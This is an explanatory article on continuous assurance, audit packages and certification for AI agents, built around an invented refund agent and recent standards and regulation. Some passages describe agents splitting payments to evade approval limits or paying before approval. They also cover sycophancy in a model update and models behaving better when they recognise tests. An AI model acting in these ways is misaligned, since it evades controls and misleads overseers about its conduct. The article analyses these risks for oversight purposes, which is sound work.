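# Continuous assurance and on-demand audit packages for autonomous AI systems

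## What continuous assurance and audit packages are

Continuous assurance means keeping a claim about a system, the evidence for that claim and the judgement on it valid for as long as the system runs and changes. An audit package is a bounded portion of that evidence, together with the claims it supports and the gaps the operator knows of. The operator provides it on request to anyone entitled to ask for it. Researchers at Bell Laboratories developed the core technique of continuous assurance for billing systems in the late 1980s. It has more recently been applied to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, such as a payment service or a customer database, to pursue a task over several steps with little or no approval of each step.

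An invented example helps to fix the terms. A shop runs an agent that handles refund requests, 60,000 cases a quarter. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, works out what the shop owes and pays it. It may pay up to €200 alone. Above that it needs a member of staff to approve first, and 1,800 cases a quarter exceed the limit. The shop, as the agent's operator, makes two claims:

1. The agent makes no payment above €200 without approval.
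2. At most 1% of refunds are wrong.

A claim in this sense is a statement that evidence can support or refute. "Our agent is trustworthy" does not qualify until somebody says what would count against it. A control is a mechanism outside the model's own judgement that limits, detects or reverses what the agent does. The approval rule is a control if the payment service refuses any sum above €200 that lacks an approval, but not if the shop has only written "ask first" into the agent's instructions.

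### Three parties, a subject matter and criteria

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves. Accountants have worked out what this requires in the most detail. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checking things other than past financial figures, requires three parties in an assurance engagement. A practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, a responsible party answers for what is being examined, and intended users are the people whose confidence the conclusion is meant to raise. For the refund agent, these could be an outside auditor, the shop, and the shop's insurer.

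ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, rules out any assurance engagement whose only user is the responsible party. A dashboard read only by the shop's own operations team is therefore not assurance, however accurate its figures. ICAEW also treats it as essential that the responsible party acknowledge its responsibility. This is less of a formality with agents than with annual accounts, because the shop may rent the model from one company and the surrounding software from another, and each of the three can blame the other two when something goes wrong.

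The subject matter here is the agent's conduct over a given quarter. The IAASB distinguishes it from the information that results from measuring it, such as the shop's statement that 0.8% of refunds were wrong. The criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. For the shop, they are the €200 limit, the refund policy and an agreed rule for what makes a refund wrong. Without such a rule, two honest auditors might disagree about whether a correct sum paid three weeks late counts as wrong, and they would then report different error rates for the same agent. The shop can measure the conduct itself and have the practitioner check the result, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, or the practitioner can measure it directly.

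An auditor also examines the whole configured system, which consists of the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. If the same model is given a €2,000 limit or access to a different customer database, it becomes part of a different system, and evidence about the original does not automatically apply to it.

Much useful testing falls outside the definition of assurance. The IAASB excludes consulting work and engagements in which a firm carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the results without a conclusion. A security company that spends a week trying to trick the refund agent into overpaying may produce excellent evidence, but it has not given assurance until someone weighs that evidence against criteria and commits to a conclusion for a third party.

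### Limited and reasonable assurance

A practitioner's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of passing a materially false statement to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion, roughly "in our opinion the shop's statement about its agent is free from material misstatement". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything has come to their attention that makes them believe the statement is materially wrong. The IAASB's definitions do not set a percentage for either level, but limited assurance must still raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". If the practitioner can reach neither level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the users, the practitioner must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

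The two are easy to confuse in a report because "nothing came to our attention" sounds like "there was nothing". Suppose that 18 of the shop's 1,800 large payments in a quarter went out without approval. An auditor who examines 25 payments chosen at random from the 1,800 has about a 78% chance of missing all 18 (0.99 to the power of 25). The auditor could then truthfully report that nothing came to their attention, even though Claim 1 is false. Matching all 1,800 payments against the approval records would find all 18, provided that the records are complete and genuine. A script can do that in seconds, so the stronger conclusion may take little more work than the weaker one for this claim. Claim 2 is harder to check because someone has to judge whether each refund was right.

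### Monitoring, auditing and assurance

People use "continuous monitoring", "continuous auditing" and "continuous assurance" almost interchangeably, but they differ in who does the work and what it produces. The table takes its division of labour from *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a guide the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published in September 2025, and applies it to the shop.

| Activity | Who does it | What it yields | At the shop |
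|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Management: the team that runs the agent, and the risk and compliance staff who oversee it | Figures and alerts to act on | The operations team gets an alert when a payment above €200 has no approval |
| Continuous auditing | Internal audit, or another checker who does not run the agent | A conclusion against stated criteria, each time the check runs | An auditor's script takes payments from the bank's records, looks for the matching approvals and reports whether Claim 1 held |
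| Continuous assurance | The checker, who combines the audit results with tests of management's monitoring | A current judgement that other people can rely on | The auditor also tests whether the operations team's alert works, then concludes whether both claims still hold |

None of this has to happen in real time. The IIA bases the frequency on risk, the rhythm of the business and how closely management already monitors the activity. Its examples are daily checks for duplicate invoices, checks every pay period for payroll and monthly checks for purchase cards. The IIA's 2025 guide uses a monthly scan as its example for checking operating-system patches, up from a quarterly scan in the edition it replaced, *Continuous Auditing* (2015). The shop has about 20 payments a day above the limit, so a daily check of Claim 1 takes little work, while a monthly estimate may be enough for Claim 2.

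The IIA also says that the more thoroughly management monitors, the less testing auditors need to do themselves. This holds only if the monitoring is reliable, so auditors are to check which anomalies it caught, how management responded, and who can change the monitoring software. The last check matters because if someone has switched off an alert, a misbehaving agent can look the same as one that behaved well.

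GRC Report's *The Idea of Continuous Assurance* objects that auditors who watch transactions are doing management's job, and that they should get management to do it unless they have an overriding need to look for themselves, such as a risk of fraud by management. The objection is strong in the shop's case, because if only the auditor's script matches payments with approvals, the shop has no detection of its own and the auditor ends up assessing a safeguard that the auditor operates. The IIA also warns that auditors who take ownership of monitoring may lose their independence. But with AI agents, auditors could have an overriding need to look for themselves in many cases, because operators often save money by letting agents run fast and unsupervised and so have some reason not to monitor them closely.

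GRC Report also argues that it is a mistake to limit continuous auditing to what technology can do, and that seems right. A script can establish that an employee clicked "approve" 20 times on Tuesday, but an auditor would have to sit next to the employee to learn whether they read any of the 20 cases.

Continuous assurance for agents has to serve a wider audience. The IIA has in mind a company's internal auditors reporting to its board and senior management, but the people who want to rely on claims about an agent are often outside the company. Agents also change. When the shop moves to a newer model on 1 March, February's error rate describes a system that is no longer running. Each piece of evidence therefore needs a validity period, the time during which people may rely on it provided that nothing it depends on has changed. It also needs reassessment triggers, events such as a model update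 or an incident that oblige someone to test the claim again. Pre-deployment certification, a one-time judgement before release that a system meets stated requirements, has neither unless someone adds them.

### From telephone bills to agents

The first system of this kind dealt with corporate billing. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), a Bell Laboratories paper, presented the method as an answer to the problems of auditing large database systems, and Miklos Vasarhelyi and F. B. Halper described it to the auditing profession in a 1991 journal article. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, explained how it worked. Copies of the billing system's management reports went over a network to a separate audit workstation, where software extracted a few direct measurements, or metrics: the number of bills due, the number held back because of severe data errors, and the total dollars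 billed. The software then tested relationships among the metrics, which Vasarhelyi called analytics. For instance, dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed checks, plus or minus any change in the invoices held over. A deviation beyond the expected range set off an alarm at one of four levels, from a minor fault in the audit software to a warning for top management.

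Tests that an auditor would normally run once a year ran every day, and the auditor stepped in when an exception appeared. Vasarhelyi acknowledged that starting up probably cost more than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to decide how large a deviation should raise an alarm. A more ambitious design, with audit modules inside the billing system, would have shown the auditor much more but risked slowing the system down. Anyone who sets up monitoring for an AI agent today faces the same three problems.

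In 1999 the Canadian and American institutes of accountants published a joint research report that extended continuous auditing to independent auditors outside the company. These auditors would issue written reports at the same time as the events concerned, or shortly afterwards. In information security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Special Publication 800-137 (2011) described continuous monitoring as ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support an organisation's own decisions about risk. Assurance for agents needs to provide a conclusion for others, as in accounting, and also let an organisation know its own condition in time to act, as in security.

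AI entered the auditing literature largely as a tool for auditors. The IIA's 2025 guide suggests many uses for it, such as reading contracts or spotting duplicate payments. Auditing an AI agent is harder to fit to the Bell Laboratories method, which relied on the audited process following the same steps every time, because an agent chooses its steps anew in each case. In Vasarhelyi's long-distance billing example, every call passed through the same seven stages, from the arrival of the magnetic tapes to the printing of the bill, so an auditor could write down in advance which quantities had to agree from one stage to the next.

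### Why the answer is not enough

Vasarhelyi thought it essential, even for billing, to keep records of individual transactions and be able to trace each one's path. The equivalent for an agent is the trace, an ordered record of one run's inputs, tool calls, approvals and effects.

Suppose the shop owes a customer €340 for a broken coffee machine. In one run, the agent asks for approval, an employee grants it at 10:02, and the agent pays at 10:03. In a second run, the agent pays at 10:03, but the approval arrives at 10:20. In a third, it sends two payments of €170 without asking anyone. The customer receives the correct amount in all three runs, so a check that compares the final result with the refund policy passes them all, even though only the first was authorised.

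Auditors know the split payment well from human bookkeepers. Among the warning signs in the IIA's case study of manual accounting entries are transactions that someone appears to have split in order to stay under an approval threshold. (Claim 1, read literally, survives the split, since neither payment exceeds €200. That is a flaw in the claim, and the operator would do well to find it before the agent does.)

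Skipping approval matters even when the customer gets the right amount, because the approval step exists for the cases in which the agent is wrong. An agent that can pay €340 without approval can probably pay €3,400 without approval, and a run of correct payments would not reveal this. A refund can also be wrong even though the agent followed every rule. If an employee approves €340 for a coffee machine that works perfectly well, the trace will show no violation. Claim 1 can therefore be checked from the traces, but checking Claim 2 requires someone to review the refunds themselves.

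### The audit package

An audit package is a bounded, verifiable set of claims, evidence, configuration records and declared gaps that answers one request. It exists because traces of 60,000 cases a quarter, full of customers' names and purchases, are more than anyone should hand over or would want to receive. A configuration record lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions and controls in force at a given time. The requester is the regulator, customer, insurer, court or investigator entitled to ask for the package.

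Suppose the shop's insurer asks in November about large payments in the first two weeks of June. The package would centre on Claim 1, the traces of the about 280 payments above the limit in that fortnight, and the record of what was running at the time. It would leave out the error rate under Claim 2, and it would also leave out the thousands of smaller refunds unless the insurer has reason to suspect split payments among them.

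The declared gaps are as much a part of the package as the evidence. The IAASB's definition of misstatement includes omissions, intentional or not. If the shop's logging failed for six hours on 9 June and the package omits this, the package is misstated even though every document in it is accurate. The shop can't fill the gap in November, because by then it may have changed the model twice, and rerunning the June cases would only show what the new model does.

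## Deciding whether a pre-deployment certificate is enough

The shop could avoid much of this work if somebody certified the agent once, before launch, and everyone relied on that certificate. Whether that is enough depends on what a certificate covers, and at least one company that issues them describes that coverage narrowly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, wrote in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria. Assurance about a deployment is a judgement on whether the controls for a particular use are well designed and, where relevant, work where the system runs.

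| | Pre-deployment certificate | Continuous assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | The configured system as submitted, or the organisation that runs it | The configured system as it runs, including each change to it |
| Timing | Once, before release | Repeatedly, for as long as the agent runs |
| Evidence | Test results, documents, interviews | Traces of real cases, configuration records, reviewed samples, repeated tests |
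| What ends validity | An expiry date, if there is one, or withdrawal by the certifier | A change in anything the evidence depends on, an incident, or the end of the validity period |
| Who acts on a bad result | The certifier refuses, and the operator fixes the agent or does not release it | The operator pauses or repairs the agent, and the checker revises the conclusion |
| Cost | One large bill, then very little | Set-up, then a steady cost for storage, staff and review |
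| What it cannot show | How the agent behaves after a change, or in situations the tests left out | Whether the agent is safe to start, or how often it fails in ways that have not happened yet |

The row on bad results favours the certificate more than it may seem to, because an operator who needs the certificate has to satisfy the certifier before releasing the agent. After release, stopping the agent costs the operator money every day, and an outside checker usually has no power to stop it.

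### Four ways a sound finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about what they examined and still give people the wrong idea about the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, which means treating a part or a simplified version of something as enough to judge the whole. The paper focuses on companies that build the most capable models, but a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds can make all four of the mistakes the paper describes.

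An auditor may see only the best-behaved of a developer's systems, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Developers keep many versions of their models running, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public flagship. The shop, for example, might have a certified refund agent on its website and a second copy in the back office, where staff use it to settle disputes with wholesale customers. The back-office copy has a limit of €5,000 because the office manager found the approvals tedious. The website agent's certificate is accurate but doesn't cover the back-office copy, so anyone who takes it to cover all of the shop's AI will look for the losses in the wrong place.

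Configuration drift can make a certificate misleading even when the model stays the same, because an operator can change the rest of the system in an afternoon. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for issuing vouchers, which customers can exchange for cash. The payment service still blocks any payment above €200 without approval, but nobody has applied that rule to vouchers, so the agent can issue a €340 voucher without approval. Brundage and colleagues also count it as configuration drift when an auditor tests a staging copy that never matched the live system. They describe most outside assessments of AI today as one-off snapshots, and say that companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to reassess them.

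Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. Suppose the shop adds a delivery agent, which compensates customers for late parcels and has its own limit of €200. A dishwasher arrives late and broken. The refund agent pays €190 for the damage and the delivery agent pays €150 for the delay, so the customer receives €340 without any employee's approval. Each agent kept to its limit in every test, but the tests missed this problem because no tester gave both agents the same order. Conversely, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so a bad finding about the model alone can cause needless alarm.

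The last mistake is to guard and examine the wrong security boundary. The example given is a company with a well-protected public interface that keeps its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on poorly protected servers. A thief with the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. At the shop, a security firm might spend a week trying to talk the agent into paying too much and fail every time. Meanwhile, a contractor who left in spring can still edit the approvals database, and an attacker who can add an approval there doesn't need to fool the agent.

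Brundage and colleagues insist that these errors are predictable and not rare, though they support this with reasoning and examples rather than a count. The reasoning is persuasive, but it only partly supports continuous assurance, because configuration drift is the only one of the four errors that arises mainly from changes over time. Continuous checking repeats the scope it was given at the start, so a script that checks the website agent every hour will never cover the back-office copy, and a daily check of each agent's payments separately will pass the dishwasher case every day.

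Their remedy is to audit the company as a whole, which seems right for a developer of frontier models. The shop can probably get most of the benefit by keeping up-to-date lists of every agent that can move money and every route by which money can leave.

### Passing fresh tests

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, released the exact version it had tested, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually.

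Before releasing a new version of its model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills and behaviour, ran safety evaluations, had in-house experts talk to the model, and had a small number of users compare it with the old version. The automated results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users by flattering them or by endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. It decided to release the model based on the automated results and the user comparison.

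The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early explanation describes another case in which individually safe parts were unsafe in combination. It believes that the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

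If a certifier had approved this model on 24 April using OpenAI's criteria, the certificate would have been accurate but useless to anyone worried about sycophancy, because a pass covers only the traits someone thought to test. Live use exposed the problem in about two days, which rereading the test results would not have done.

The expert testers noticed something and OpenAI overruled them, so the episode doesn't show that testing before release had failed. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when the user trials look good. A certifier with a similar rule might have stopped the update.

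Conditions also favored monitoring in this case. Sycophancy appears in ordinary conversations, where the people it affects can see it, and OpenAI could undo the change by restoring the old model. But if the refund agent leaked one customer's address in every 10,000 cases, nobody would know within a few days, and restoring the old model would not bring the addresses back. Because GPT-4o was working as a chat model, the episode also doesn't show how often agents with payment tools pass their tests and then misbehave.

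OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, so an outsider who had tested ChatGPT in March would have had little reason to doubt that the result still applied.

A test can mislead even when it covers the right trait. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, its error rate in tests will be lower than in real use. Suppose the refund agent gets 1.6% of real refunds wrong, but recognises half of the certifier's cases as tests and makes no mistakes in those. The certifier measures an error rate of 0.8% and passes the agent on Claim 2, which allows 1%.

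If *e* is the real error rate and *a* is the share of test cases the agent recognises as tests, the certifier measures *e* × (1 − *a*), assuming that the agent makes no errors in the cases it recognises. A certifier who knew *a* could correct for it, but *a* is hard to measure. A tester can count the cases in which the agent writes that the situation looks like a test, but this count misses the cases in which the agent recognises the test without mentioning it.

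Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends. The report lists limitations of this argument, including that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more prevalent than the company believes. This does not establish that the models behave worse outside tests, since a model can recognise a test and still act as it otherwise would. But it does mean that Anthropic is unsure how far to trust its models' test results, even though it has unusually good access to the models.

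Evidence from real use avoids much of this problem because there is no test for the agent to recognise, although the agent might still behave differently if it expected somebody to read the record. Claim 1 is safer than Claim 2 here if the payment service enforces the approval rule, because that enforcement doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its situation.

### The case for certificates

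Some harm cannot be undone, and monitoring can only report it. An agent that deletes the customer database, or emails 4,000 home addresses to a stranger, has done the damage before anyone reads the alert, so someone has to decide beforehand whether it should be able to do such things. Anthropic's Risk Report makes a similar distinction, addressing irreversible and reversible threats from internal use under separate headings. The report also describes a review that takes place before the company deploys a model even to its own staff.

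A fixed standard also makes comparison easier. If five vendors put their refund agents through the same tests under the same conditions, a shop can rank the agents by their results. Monitoring figures from different businesses are harder to compare, because each business has different customers and defines a wrong refund differently.

A certificate also costs less per buyer because many buyers can share one assessment. Suppose a vendor sells the same refund agent to 300 shops, and a proper assessment costs €30,000. A single certificate works out at €100 a shop. If every shop commissioned its own assessment, the total would be €9 million, and in practice most small shops would go without. A buyer can also check a certificate in minutes, whereas a continuous record is useful only if somebody reads and understands it.

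These are good arguments, but they concern whether the agent may start, which is the decision a certifier helps somebody make. The shop and its insurer also need to decide repeatedly whether it may carry on, and for that they need evidence from after the start. Certification and later checks also depend on each other. People can tell that the live system has drifted from what the certifier examined only if they have a record of it, and they need later checks to find out what the certifier's tests missed.

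The arguments about price and comparison also weaken once each shop sets its own limits, connects its own tools and trains its own staff. The 300 shops then share a model and some software, but not a configured system. AIUC similarly argues that a provider's certificate can inform a bank's checks but does not by itself show that the bank has configured and controlled its own system properly. It makes sense for the vendor's certificate to cover what the 300 shops share, and for each shop to produce evidence about the rest.

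### Certificates with repeat checks

Several existing schemes fall between one-time and continuous assessment. They differ in how often reviewers repeat the assessment, and even more in what the reviewers examine.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, follows a three-year cycle. A certification body audits the organisation in two stages, returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and then starts again with recertification. The auditors examine, among other things, the organisation's risk and impact assessments and its reasons for adopting or omitting each of the standard's 38 listed controls. BSI, the British standards body, has since released ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for anyone who audits and certifies these management systems.

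All of this concerns management. On a surveillance visit, an auditor could learn that the shop has a procedure for approving a new model and followed it on 1 March, but would not normally learn whether the refunds in April were right. The visits are annual, and the agent handles 240,000 cases between them.

AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, comes much closer to testing how an agent behaves. The version released on 15 July 2026 requires operators to have outside experts test the agent's use of tools at least every three months, including by trying to make it act without authority. Other quarterly tests cover harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the agent's remit and resistance to manipulation. AIUC-accredited auditors assess the controls, and AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and then issues the certificate.

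AIUC uses a refund agent as a hypothetical example. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence consists of the settings that restrict its tools, the transaction limits, records of its tool calls, and an independent test in which someone tries to make the agent overstep. Human approval is a supplemental control that the operator may select. An agent could therefore apparently hold the certificate without an approval step, so the shop's insurer could not infer Claim 1 from it.

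Quarterly outside testing also leaves gaps. If the testers come on 15 January and 15 April and the shop changes its model on 1 March, the new system handles about 30,000 cases before they test it. The standard partly covers this gap by requiring operators to test significant changes internally before deployment, but for six weeks only the operator has checked the new system.

A sharper criticism comes from the security executive Lenny Zeltser, who objects in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors choose which agent to certify and with which tools. This leaves room for portfolio blindness. Vendors also choose their auditor, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for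 their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents went wrong. That gives them a real incentive to prevent harm, but only harm that the insurance covers, and customers who don't notice that a refund was too small won't make a claim. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers could produce false confidence.

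Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The advice seems sound because a public listing may contain little information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for a sales-coaching product in an industry registry, contains a date, version 1.0 of the standard and a general description of quarterly adversarial testing, but no model version or test result.

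Brundage and colleagues go further and propose "live" certificates, which list the conditions they rest on and automatically lose their status, pending review, when one of those conditions changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic makes its own argument about how dangerous its models are. Unlike a certificate, the reports are not issued by an outside body and don't have to meet an external standard. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, version 3.0 of the company's policy on catastrophic risk committed it to a report every three to six months. That policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 on 8 July and has sections on the reports' timing, contents, redactions and external review. Since version 3.2, in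 April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

The August 2026 report has some strengths that a certificate usually lacks. Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the whole case. One of the claims, for example, is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also discusses unreleased models, which gives some protection against portfolio blindness.

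METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on AI that automates AI research, with access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it. This is more useful to an outsider than a pass mark because it shows where the doubt is. However, the review came late, on 5 November, 113 days after the date at which METR was judging the models.

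One weakness of the Risk Reports is that the standard they use can change between reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything rests on trust. The company went from version 3.2 to version 3.4 in ten weeks. By August, it had to explain that it had updated two thresholds since the previous Risk Report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes its changes, which helps, but readers who want to know whether risk has risen or fallen since the last report must work out how much of the difference comes from the new thresholds. The shop would also need evidence from elsewhere about its own payment limits, because a report on a model's risks doesn't cover them.

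### A rule for choosing

An operator can start by identifying the worst thing the agent could do in a single run. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, someone outside the team that built the agent should assess the system before release, and a control should block that action. Monitoring after release is still useful, but it cannot replace that assessment.

Most harm from a refund agent builds up more slowly, case by case, and here a rough calculation helps:

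exposure = cases per day × increase in the error rate × loss per error that nobody can recover × days until someone notices and stops it

The shop has about 667 cases a day. Suppose a change to the agent raises the share of wrong refunds from 0.8% to 3%, and each wrong refund costs €40 that the shop cannot get back. The shop then loses about an extra €590 a day. If nobody notices the change, this loss can reach €53,000 by the next quarterly test or €214,000 by the next annual audit. The shop can use these sums to judge what more frequent checks are worth.

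How long a pre-deployment certificate remains useful depends on how quickly the system and its conditions change. If the shop freezes the model, prompts, tools and limits, and its customers and fraudsters behave much as before, the certifier's result should still be reasonably reliable. If the shop changes any part of the system every month, an annual certificate covers only one of the year's twelve configurations.

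| Worst plausible harm | System or surroundings change rarely | System or surroundings change often |
|---|---|---|
| Small, or easy to undo | A certificate with a renewal date is enough | Continuous assurance; a certificate is optional |
| Severe, or impossible to undo | A certificate before release, blocking controls and periodic checks | Both, with a new decision before each significant change takes effect |

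An operator should apply the table to each power separately, because one agent's powers can belong in different cells. The risk of ordinary overpayments puts the refund agent's power to pay refunds in the top right. If the agent can also delete customer accounts, that power belongs in the bottom right, where assurance is most expensive. The agent does not need to delete accounts to pay refunds, so the shop would do better to remove that power than to pay for assurance about it.

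## Finding out who may ask for evidence, and by when

The shop has to decide what to record, and how long to keep it, before it knows what anyone will ask for. If it deletes its traces after six months, it will have nothing to show a court in the second year. If it keeps 60,000 cases a quarter for ten years, with names, addresses and complaints, it may break data protection law. Listing everyone who could ask for evidence, and on what basis, helps the shop choose a retention period.

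Much of the list comes from the EU's AI Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, and a deployer is a business that uses an AI system. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which are those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and those for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging who should get credit. Several US states have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The table gives the position in December 2026.

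| Who may ask | Basis | What they may ask for | How long to keep it | Time to answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national market surveillance authority, which polices products | AI Act, Articles 18, 19, 21 and 74 | Documents showing that a high-risk system meets the rules, and its logs | Documents 10 years, logs at least 6 months | Article 21 sets no number of days | From 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
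| The same authority, after a serious incident | AI Act, Article 73 | A report from the provider | No separate period | At most 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 in the gravest cases | In effect waits for the dates above |
| The AI Office, part of the European Commission | AI Act, Article 91 | Documentation of a general-purpose model | Article 91 sets no period | The request sets it | In force since 2 August 2026 |
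| The AI Office | AI Act, Article 75a | Access to, and data about, systems whose provider also built the model | As long as the Office orders | The request sets it | Powers in force, high-risk duties still to come |
| Any individual customer | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 12 and 15 | A copy of their own personal data | No longer than the purpose requires | One month, with a possible two more | In force |
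| A data protection authority | GDPR, Article 58 | Any information it needs for its work, and access to the personal data a company processes | No longer than the purpose requires | The authority sets it | In force |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Frontier developers' safety frameworks and incident reports, and audit results in Illinois | California: 5 years for anything cut from a published document | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York: 72 hours. Illinois audit: yearly | California in force. New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 |
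| Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Rule 17a-4 | A securities firm's business records | 3 or 6 years for most records | "Promptly" | In force |
| Business customers and insurers | A contract or policy | Whatever the parties agreed | As agreed | As agreed | Binding once signed |
| US security and standards agencies | Key practices of October 2026 | Details of agent incidents | None | None | Voluntary |

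Few of these rows apply to the refund agent. Handling refunds is not one of the AI Act's sensitive uses, and the shop doesn't train frontier models. Those who can demand records about the agent today include the shop's customers, the data protection authority, the other parties to the shop's contracts, and a court if somebody sues. Tax and bookkeeping law also covers the agent's payments, as it would if an employee made them. But the shop could, in an afternoon, make a change that causes the first row to apply.

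### How a shop becomes a provider

Suppose the shop lets the agent decide which customers may pay by instalments, using their order history to judge how likely they are to pay. This is a sensitive use because it assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a business that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The company that sold the agent is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

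The original vendor must then help, which includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors of general-purpose agents have good reason to put that in their terms. The shop could then have to give a regulator documents that it has no right to obtain, so it should read those terms before adding instalments.

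### When the high-risk duties begin

In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive for companies than expected.

Systems already in use on the relevant date stay outside the duties until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the shop launched its instalment agent in November 2027 and then left its design unchanged, it could lawfully run the agent for years without the documents and logs that a competitor launching in January 2028 would need. An agent whose operator replaces the model twice a year seems unlikely to keep the exemption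 for long, although the Act has no simple test of how large a change has to be.

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 of the Act, on monitoring after release and on incidents. Read literally, they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom the two articles could bind before December 2027. A provider still has reason to build the monitoring early, because it will need to be working on the first day.

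### What a provider has to keep

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include a description of the system and its versions, how the provider developed and tested it, dated and signed test reports, the provider's changes to the system over its life, and the plan for monitoring it in use. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. An operator who keeps good configuration records already has much of this material. However, the documentation describes the system in general, so it would not show the shop's insurer what the agent did in the first two weeks of June.

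The logs are supposed to fill that gap. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people spot situations where the system may present a risk, monitor it after release, and follow its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides what is appropriate to log. An agent's log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 without showing whether an employee approved a decision before or after the agent acted on it, which was the difference between the first two coffee-machine refunds.

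Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the shop starts its instalment agent on 1 March 2028, it must keep the documentation until 1 March 2038, but under the six-month minimum it could delete the first day's logs on 1 September 2028. For the next nine and a half years, a regulator could read how the agent was supposed to decide but would have no logs of that day's decisions. Six months looks too short to be appropriate for this agent, since customers may dispute a refusal of credit long afterwards.

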